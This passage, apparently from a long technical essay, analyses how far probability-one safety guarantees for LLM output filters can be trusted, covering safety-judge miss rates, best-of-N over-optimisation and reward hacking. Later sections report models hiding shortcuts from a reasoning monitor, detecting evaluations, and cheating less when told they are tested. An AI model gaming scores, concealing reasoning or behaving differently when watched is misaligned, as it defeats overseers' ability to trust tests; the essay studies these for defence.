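An almost-sure guarantee sets P(S) to 1, which removes the last term. It puts no limit on P(harm given S), the share of approved responses that are harmful anyway. The table shows how much the bound falls when P(S) rises from 0.999 to 1:

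| Harmful share of approved responses | Bound at P(S) = 0.999 | Bound at P(S) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.47% | 31.54% | 31.47% |
| 0.56% | 0.66% | 0.56% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.001% |

A probability-one guarantee lowers the bound by at most a tenth of a percentage point. This reduction is negligible in the first row, but it makes the bound 100 times smaller in the last. The guarantee therefore helps most when the developer's cost model is already extremely accurate.

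### Resampling until a response passes

Suppose a cost model misses 5% of harmful responses and rejects 2% of harmless ones, and the system keeps drawing responses until one passes, so every released response is within the budget. If 10% of raw responses are harmful, then 1,000 draws contain 100 harmful responses, of which 5 pass, and 900 harmless ones, of which 882 pass. The harmful share of released responses is 5/887, or 0.56%. If 90% of raw responses are harmful, 45 harmful and 98 harmless ones pass, and the share is 45/143, or 31%.

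The filter divides the odds of harm (the ratio of harmful to harmless responses) by 0.98/0.05, or about 20, whatever the initial odds. That reduction is ample when harmful responses are uncommon but far too small when most responses are harmful.

A refusal fallback does much better on dangerous prompts. If the system draws once and refuses when the response fails, harmful responses make up 5% of the raw harmful share and can never exceed 5% of all replies:

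| Raw responses that are harmful | Harmful replies with resampling | Average draws | Harmful replies with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.03 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.56% | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 1.9 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 31% | 7 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 83% | 17 | 4.95% |

If the model answered some prompt harmfully every time, the resampling system would draw about 20 responses on average until the cost model wrongly scored one as within the budget, and would then return that response. The system would therefore satisfy the budget with probability one while always returning a harmful response to that prompt.

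Improving the cost model would help more than raising P(S) from 0.999 to 1. Halving the miss rate from 5% to 2.5% lowers the harmful share from 0.56% to 0.28% in the 10% case and from 31% to 19% in the 90% case.

These calculations assume that the cost model misses 5% of the harmful responses to each prompt. In practice, misses tend to cluster, so a model with the same average miss rate might catch nearly all harmful responses on one subject and almost none on another.

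### How often safety judges miss harm

Most published error rates are for safety judges, also called guards, such as the guardrail model that supplies C-SafeGen's costs.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 responses, 50 of which at least two of three people had labelled harmful. The judges missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful responses. The lowest rate is one miss in 50, so that judge's true miss rate could be as high as 9% (the 95% upper limit).

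The researchers then had another language model rewrite the responses in different styles. Human labels hardly changed, with at least 99% agreement. When the responses were rewritten as stories, however, one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, and another's from 2% to 12%. Bullet points made almost no difference. If a resampling filter used the second judge and 10% of raw responses were harmful, the harmful share of released responses would rise from about 0.25% to 1.4%, with no change in the budget or the guarantee.

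None of those rewrites were meant to deceive the judges. When Eiras and colleagues altered responses to mislead the judges but left the harmful content in place, the judge with the best original score missed all 50 harmful responses.

A larger test gave less flattering results for some of the same judges. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran 18 guards on 5,000 responses to ordinary and adversarial prompts in English and Chinese. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful responses that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table compares the two tests, with F1 for the original wording:

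| Judge | False alarms | Misses, original | Misses, story style | F1 on 100 responses | F1 on 5,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 93% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 12% | 4% | 2% | 92% | 66% |
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 84% | Not tested |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 10% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 58% |

The best guard in the larger test, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 score of 86% on final responses. Its miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 24%, because a guard with no false alarms would reach the same F1 by catching 76% of the harmful responses. The labels came mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

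*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports more encouraging figures. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their agreement on whether a response gave useful help with something harmful had a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A simple search for telltale phrases labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

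*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts on hate speech with human labels. The two agreed on 86.4% of an older collection, where the most common error was a false alarm. They also agreed on 788 of 900 newer samples, which came from nine language models. Three OpenAI models accounted for only one of the 112 disagreements. On samples from the other six models, GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels 18.5% of the time. An average error rate would therefore be a poor guide for a developer whose model resembles one of those six.

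### The subject and the judge's instructions

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. This is a problem for guarantees about the painkiller question, because a dangerous dose can appear in calm, professional prose.

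But guards can do well in medicine when they judge questions instead of answers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, with false-alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. The same two guards had F1 scores below 50% on the prompts in Wu and colleagues' test. Since 57% of those prompts were harmful, each guard must have missed at least 40% of the harmful ones.

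PolyGuard had a similar reversal. Its larger version came second among the 18 guards on final responses. But in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, PolyGuard disagreed with the reference labels on 32.1% of cases about unethical content and 94.6% of those about violence and terrorism. The queries were untransformed, and most other judges had fairly low disagreement rates on them. The benchmarks apply different policies, which may explain part of the gap. A developer can't assume that a miss rate measured on one benchmark will hold on another or for real users.

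Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses in every configuration, whereas ChatGPT did the opposite.

When the judge is a general-purpose model, its instructions are part of the cost model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the same instructions on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assessed six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The judge classified 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful under one version and 37.5% of the same responses under another. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or style shifted the share classified as harmful by up to 20.1 percentage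 points.

Most of this variation came from copyright, where the rate of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. The rate did not vary for harassment because the judge found no harmful responses under any wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version was right. Still, a developer could raise a system's measured safety rate by 24 points by rewording the judge's instructions.

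Judges also sometimes fail to give a usable verdict, as happened in 4.6% of cases in Zhang's experiment. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's own safety filter often refused to assess responses, especially those that violated human rights. Researchers can leave such cases out of their accuracy figures, but a live filter has to either release or reject each response. If it releases unscored responses, its guarantee no longer holds, so it has to reject them.

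Finally, harm can appear in text that the cost model doesn't score, such as the reasoning many models write out before they answer. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a model refused to explain how to get a prohibited item past airport security, but its reasoning described ways to do it. If users can see the reasoning, a guarantee about the final response doesn't cover everything they receive. Scoring the reasoning as well would help, although most of the guards did worse on reasoning than on final responses.

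### How search finds the scorer's mistakes

A measured miss rate describes ordinary responses, but a system that searches many responses for the best score tends to return unusual ones, including those the scorer overrates.

Suppose 90% of a model's responses are harmless. Another 9.9% are harmful, and the cost model correctly puts them over the budget. The last 0.1% are also harmful, but the cost model gives them the lowest costs of all. The system draws N responses and returns the one with the lowest cost:

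| N | Returned responses within budget | Returned responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 1.0% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A little search helps a great deal because it avoids the ordinary harmful responses. With more search, the system becomes likely to draw at least one of the rare harmful responses that the cost model misses, and one is enough for the system to select it. The probability of staying within the budget only goes up, so someone monitoring only that probability wouldn't notice that harm had become more likely.

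Returning the first response within the budget, instead of the one with the lowest cost, would keep the harmful share at 0.11%. InferenceGuard ranks the responses within the budget by reward, which only partly avoids the problem. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may earn a high reward for helpfulness, so it could easily rank above a refusal if the cost model misses the harm.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation. Human labels would have been too expensive, so one reward model supplied the "gold" scores in place of human judges. Other reward models, trained on its labels, served as imperfect proxies for it. The researchers then optimised responses for the proxy score, both by picking the highest-scoring of n responses and by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and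 then fell.

For reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the result, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance. A developer who keeps optimising until the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak therefore loses the entire gain. In the 2024 paper, the same formula also fit methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

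More recent work has focused on search at the time of use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from this problem once n is large enough. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the familiar rise and fall in experiments with best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term for the stage at which a higher proxy score means a lower true one. Before that stage, the proxy may exaggerate the improvement, but more search still helps.

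Tests with human labels show the same kind of selection when the search is for harmful responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four language models and used a judge called StrongREJECT to identify successful attacks. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. People labelled 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The search collected false alarms because it selected for high harm scores, so a search for low harm scores would collect harmful outputs that the judge had missed.

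Four other judges tested in the paper did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, on a balanced sample of these outputs. Every output in the sample had already triggered an alarm from StrongREJECT, so this result doesn't measure the judges' ordinary error rate. It does suggest that judges may perform poorly on outputs selected by an earlier search. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge and one attacked model, the chance of scoring a harmful output above a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

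### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training against a score can also change which mistakes the scorer makes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that included a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

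*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes details of a small training run from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall.

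For a monitor that detects shortcuts only when the reasoning mentions them, the miss rate would have more than tripled with no change to the monitor. If shortcuts also became 26% more common overall, the number it missed would have roughly quadrupled. But because the reasoning would have mentioned shortcuts much less often, the monitor's results could have looked like an improvement.

Best-of-N can only choose among responses the model already produces, but training can make a rare kind of miss common. A developer who trains against a cost model therefore needs to measure its miss rate again on the finished system, using labels from another source.

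### Calibrating the judge to human labels

One response to these problems is to trust a judge only when it is likely to agree with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) estimates how confident a judge is in each verdict and uses human-labelled examples to set a confidence threshold. Below the threshold, the judge abstains or passes the case to a stronger and more expensive model. The method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the cases that receive a verdict. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% and decided almost 80% of the cases, even when it used much cheaper models for part of the judging.

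Those experiments tested which of two responses people prefer, not whether a response is harmful. An agreement level of 80% would be far too low for a safety filter, since it allows one verdict in five to be wrong. A developer could use the same approach to limit the harmful share of approved responses, for example to 1%, and have the system refuse whenever the judge abstains.

That limit, like HC-RLHF's, would depend on the mix of prompts. The resampling system above meets it when 10% of raw responses are harmful but not when 90% are. A limit on the miss rate depends less on the mix. With a 5% miss rate and a refusal fallback, at most 5% of replies are harmful under any mix, provided the harmful responses stay similar. A change in writing style can break that condition, as it did for the judge whose misses tripled.

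*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a simple way to keep the miss rate low, which is to set the threshold at the lowest score the classifier gives to any known harmful example, so that it misses none of them. With 100 harmful examples, a new one from the same source has at most a 1-in-101 chance of scoring below the threshold, averaged over possible sets of examples. For a particular set, the miss rate is at most about 3% with 95% confidence. The drawback is that a single harmful example with an unusually low score lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

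### Ensembles, pessimistic scores and limits on search

Another approach is to release a response only if several judges approve it. If three judges each miss 5% of harmful responses and their errors are independent, all three miss 0.0125%. If they make the same errors, the figure stays at 5%. Without assuming independence, the only guarantee is that the group misses no more harmful responses than its best judge. False alarms can add up, so three judges that each reject 2% of harmless responses can together reject up to 6%.

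The evidence suggests judges share many errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other on some kinds of request but still disagreed with people. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge could be right as little as 17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges' average scores did not clearly match human ratings either. An ensemble should work better if its members differ in training data and method, but a developer would have to check this against human labels.

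Pessimistic scoring treats uncertainty as a reason to reject a response. A cost model can do this by adding a margin to the estimated cost when a response is unlike anything in the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies a method of this type to rewards. Its performance kept improving as N, the number of sampled responses, grew, while the performance of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell. The paper notes that an earlier remedy was so conservative that it blocked better responses that were only slightly unfamiliar.

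The guarantee a pessimistic cost estimate can give depends on what its margin covers. A margin that covers all possible responses at once with 95% confidence, like the one Wachi and colleagues used for their cost estimates in 2023, keeps that confidence however many responses the system searches. If the 95% applies to each response separately, a search through 500 responses will on average include 25 whose true cost is higher than the pessimistic estimate, and a search for low costs tends to find those 25. Proving that a margin covers all responses at once for a neural network's judgement of harm would require knowing how wrong the network can be on text that nobody has labelled.

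Limiting the search gives a guarantee that needs no such knowledge. Suppose a fraction μ of the original model's responses are misses. Best-of-N can return a miss only if at least one of its N draws is a miss, so by the union bound

P(the returned response is a miss) ≤ Nμ.

In the search example, μ is 0.1%, so the bound is 1% for N = 10, almost exactly the true figure. To keep the risk below 1% with N = 128, μ would have to be below 0.008%. To support that limit at 95% confidence, people would need to check a random sample of about 38,000 of the model's ordinary responses and find no misses, compared with 3,000 for N = 10. The bound holds only while the system draws from the original model, so it doesn't cover InferenceGuard's second round of sampling, which changes the token probabilities.

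A softer way to limit search is to not always pick the top-scoring response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies soft best-of-n, which gives finer control over the range between ordinary sampling and picking the response with the highest reward. Penalties for moving far from the original model serve a similar purpose during training. Both can stop the system near the peak of the curve, but the developer needs a measure of true quality to locate the peak, and the proxy score can't provide it.

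### When people disagree about harm

All of these remedies rely on human labels at some stage, and people often disagree about what is harmful. In the Safe RLHF data, annotators agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

Some of this comes from different definitions of harm. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply with a harmful request, even if the instructions would not work. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* counted a response as unsafe compliance only if it provided harmful content that someone could use. A confident but useless recipe for an explosive is therefore harmful only by the first definition, so a judge that approves it has made a miss only in the first study.

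Labelling errors also limit how small a risk anyone can confirm. Suppose 10,000 released responses are all harmless, but annotators wrongly mark 1% of them as harmful. The test records about 100 failures, and the developer can't show that the true rate is below 0.1%. Marking a harmful response as harmless is the more dangerous error. If a harmful medical answer is subtle enough to escape both the cost model and an annotator without medical training, the test doesn't count it as a failure.

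Asking three people and taking the majority reduces careless mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Majority voting doesn't correct an error that all three share. If none of them knows which dose of a painkiller is lethal, asking one pharmacist would help more than asking any number of other people who don't know either.

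## How much to believe a guarantee of probability one

Anyone who relies on a proof that a system almost surely stays within its budget has to judge whether their system meets the proof's premises. InferenceGuard's theorem puts the probability of going over budget at zero, but 9% of InferenceGuard's responses on Alpaca went over because the program does not meet all of the premises.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) distinguishes uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more study won't change that. We may also be unsure whether a particular coin is fair, and repeated tosses can reduce that uncertainty. A theorem about a language model gives a probability of the first kind, while an engineer's confidence that the theorem applies to a deployed system is a probability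 of the second kind.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

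P(X) = P(X given A)·P(A) + P(X given not A)·P(not A).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. That is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

A proof that X is impossible removes only the first term. Now let X be a response that goes over the budget, and suppose a proof puts its probability at zero. An engineer is 99% confident that the premises hold for the deployed system, and expects 5% of responses to go over the budget if they don't. Then

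P(X) = 0 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The table compares this with weaker theorems and with higher confidence, keeping the 5% fixed:

| Failure probability in the theorem | 99% confidence in premises | 99.9% confidence in premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 0.105% |
| One in a million | 0.0501% | 0.0051% |
| Zero | 0.05% | 0.005% |

Going from 0.1% to zero cuts the risk by about two-thirds in the first column. Going from one in a million to zero makes almost no difference, while a tenfold cut in doubt about the premises makes the risk ten times smaller. (All these figures are for responses that go over the budget. Harm that the cost model misses comes on top.)

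In this example, the failure rate is zero if the premises hold and 5% if they don't, so nobody will observe a rate of 0.05%. A short test can therefore help a lot. If the premises were false, the system would have only a 0.6% chance of producing 100 independent responses without a violation, so a clean test raises the engineer's confidence in the premises from 99% to about 99.994%. But a test of that size would almost certainly miss a flaw that caused one violation in a million responses.

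### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: its theory may be inadequate, its model may leave out something important, or its calculation may contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model neglected reactions involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

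Work on language models has similar problems, such as the bug in GreatGramma and the false theorem about C-SafeGen. Computer-checked proofs can catch such errors. They can't establish whether costs are nonnegative or whether future prompts will resemble past ones, because the proofs assume both.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. Longer arguments also have more chances for error. One safety analysis of a particle collider in New York used about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.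 After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning, though their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative.

Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate estimate of risk as easily as raise it. But it can barely lower an estimate close to zero, and it can't lower an estimate of exactly zero at all.

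Another objection is that the approach is hopeless because some doubt always remains. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce that doubt. If two independent proofs of safety each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, and the 0.05% in the example falls to 0.0005%. But two proofs about the same filter are rarely independent, since both may rely on the same cost model or code.

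The argument also applies to itself. The paper replies that even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, and only a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses this reasoning to advise courts on dangerous experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk. When an estimate is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong, as it does when a proof puts the risk at zero.

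### Whether anyone should be certain

Philosophers have long debated whether a person should ever assign a probability of exactly one or zero. Under a principle called regularity, a person should assign one only to claims that cannot be false and zero only to claims that cannot be true.

The dart with an infinitely fine point is a problem for regularity. At most ten points on the square can each have a probability of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can each have at least 1/100, and so on. We can list all the points with positive probability this way, but a square has more points than even an infinite list can include. Nearly all of them must therefore have probability zero, although the dart could land on any of them.

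Defenders of regularity can reply by giving each point an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The tosses from the second onwards also form an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads should be x too. But the full series needs the first toss to land heads as well, which has probability 1/2, so x = x/2 and x must be exactly zero. A defender can deny that all heads is equally likely in the two series, since one is only part of the other.

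A model with a length limit can still satisfy regularity, because it has a finite set of possible responses and each can have positive probability. Masking a token sets its probability to zero in the program, but this doesn't violate regularity as a rule for beliefs, because a cautious engineer still leaves some probability that the program has a bug.

Cromwell's rule advises against assigning probabilities of zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise even astronauts who came back with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

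Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a filter is broken, then sees a log entry that is 1,000 times as likely if the filter is broken as if it is working. The odds go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. If the engineer had started at 0%, no log entry could have raised the probability.

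Ordinary Bayesian updating breaks the rule, because anyone who learns a fact by observation then gives it a probability of one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a form of updating that avoids this by letting the observation stay uncertain. The exception for logical truths also needs care, because a theorem may be a logical truth, but someone who has read a 40-page proof of it can still have missed a mistake.

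In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes removing both numbers from probability theory. He converts probabilities into odds and measures them in decibels, where every 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten. A probability of 99.9% is about 30 decibels, 99.99% is about 40 and 99.999% is about 50. The difference in decibels between two probabilities is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other, and reaching 100% would take an infinite amount.

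The main reply is that ordinary probability theory needs the number one, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to it. Yudkowsky concedes that mathematicians would have to derive some theorems again. He points out that a real die might land on its edge. Adding an "anything else" outcome would bring the total back to one, but he dislikes this as inelegant. His argument is strong as advice about confidence, but it is no objection to an almost-sure guarantee, which follows from its premises by deduction. The premises have to be supported by evidence, and only a finite amount of it will ever be available.

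### Possibly perfect systems

The best case for aiming for probability one, even if some doubt always remains, comes from nuclear and aviation safety. Littlewood and Rushby discuss the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so it could plausibly have no design faults.

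Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, and an assessor assigns a probability to the system being perfect. For a simple system that has been extensively analyzed, Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

This changes the arithmetic of repeated use. Suppose a system never fails with probability p, and otherwise fails at rate q on each independent use. The chance of no failure in m uses is

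p + (1−p)(1−q)^m.

The second term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the first stays, so the chance never falls below p. The table compares the filter from the earlier example, with p = 99% and q = 5%, with a system known to fail once in 10,000 uses:

| Uses | No failure, possibly perfect system | No failure, known rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99.01% | 99.00% |
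| 1,000 | 99.00% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.00% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.00% | 0.005% |

On a single use, the possibly perfect system is five times as likely to fail as the other system. After about 100 uses, the two are equally likely to have failed at least once, and after 10,000 uses, the other system probably has.

Over a million uses, the possibly perfect system has an expected 500 failures, compared with 100 for the other system, because it has a 1% chance of being imperfect and failing 50,000 times. It is still the better choice if a single failure would be a disaster, or if people would notice the first failure and switch the system off. In the second case, an imperfect copy would be switched off after about 20 uses on average. If the harm goes unnoticed, as it can when a cost model scores it as safe, all 50,000 failures could occur.

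A very small known failure rate would work just as well in practice. A system that fails once in a trillion uses has a 99.9% chance of surviving a billion uses. But it is hard to find evidence for such a low rate. Regulators require the most critical aircraft functions to fail less than once in a billion hours, and no test can confirm that in a reasonable time. A proof or exhaustive analysis can support the claim that a simple program has no critical faults, so "it never fails" may be easier to justify than "it fails once in a trillion uses".

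### A simple check behind a complex system

A possibly perfect system is also useful as a simple backup to a complex main system. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The pair then fails only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. The probability of both is at most p_A × p_B, because whether the backup has a flaw does not vary from one demand to the next.

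This multiplication doesn't work for two ordinary systems, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands can fail together much more often than once in a million.

Both systems can still fail for a shared reason, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this, which gives a total of roughly C + p_A × p_B. With C = 10^−5, p_A = 10^−3 and p_B = 10^−2, the total is 2 × 10^−5. British assessors often refuse to accept any claimed failure probability below about 10^−4 or 10^−5, however good the analysis, because they always have some doubt about the requirements. In a later paper, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" backup.

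The same formula applies to an agent that must never send email. Suppose that after training, the agent tries to send email on one task in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the program blocking its email tool has a flaw. The formula then gives one failure in 100,000 tasks. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the agent has an unlisted route to email, this cautious formula gives about 0.1%, nearly all from that route. An attacker who can make the agent misbehave at will raises p_A to 1, and the developer then depends entirely on the blocker.

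If "failure" means harm, a learned cost model can hardly count as possibly perfect, because its developers already know that it misses some harm. A refusal filter can be possibly perfect at keeping the score within the budget, and a blocker can be possibly perfect at stopping a particular tool call.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees about their effects on the world. This requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's output may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

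Suppose an AI system prescribes a drug every 12 hours, and the specification is that a patient must never have more than 200 mg in the body. The world model assumes that each dose takes effect at once and that the body clears half of the drug in at most 12 hours. If the system never prescribes more than 100 mg at a time, the amount just after each dose is at most 100, then 150, then 175 mg, and it never reaches 200. The verifier can prove that the limit holds for every patient the world model covers.

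A patient with poor kidneys might need 36 hours to clear half the drug. The amount in the body would then reach 242 mg at the third dose and eventually approach 485 mg. The proof is correct, but its world model doesn't include patients like this one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this problem. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It need not model the whole world, since the necessary detail depends on the specification and the setting. The developers could therefore assume a clearance time of 36 hours for everyone. However, a sufficiently cautious world model can make a system safe but useless. Under this assumption, the largest safe dose would fall to 41 mg, and a patient who clears half the drug in four hours would never have more than 47 mg in the body, which may be too little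 to help.

The proposal also allows a probability distribution over world models. If one patient in 1,000 takes longer than 12 hours, the developers can include this in the calculation and guarantee 99.9% instead of 100%. The lower figure is more informative because it includes a risk that the proof of 100% leaves out. But the figure of one in 1,000 could also be wrong, and Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

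A specification can also be wrong, and a proof of correctness shows only that the software meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby made this point about software in general. They describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that ranked as healthier could no longer send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The fault lay in the requirements, so a proof that the software met them would not have prevented the failure.

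For open-ended conversation, the specification is the hardest part because nobody has an exact definition of harm. If a developer uses a learned cost model as the specification, the proof covers only the model's scores, and harmful outputs that the model scores as safe can still get through. The proposal is more promising for narrow tasks such as the dosing example, where people can agree on the limit, measure the relevant quantity and stop the system if a measurement falls outside the world model's predictions.

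### When a model suspects a test

Evidence for the premises often comes from tests. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a test supports a claimed failure rate only if its cases occur with exactly the same probabilities as in real operation and the method of judging the results is sound. Unlike conventional shutdown software, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

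A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. In the worst case, though, the model would behave perfectly whenever the thought occurred to it, and the thought would rarely occur in ordinary use. Then only 4% of test cases would reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour. A test of 3,000 responses with no failures would normally support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, but here only 120 of those responses would be informative, and the limit would be about 2.5%.

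There is some evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an evaluator who used only prompts with that line would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it by a factor of about five.

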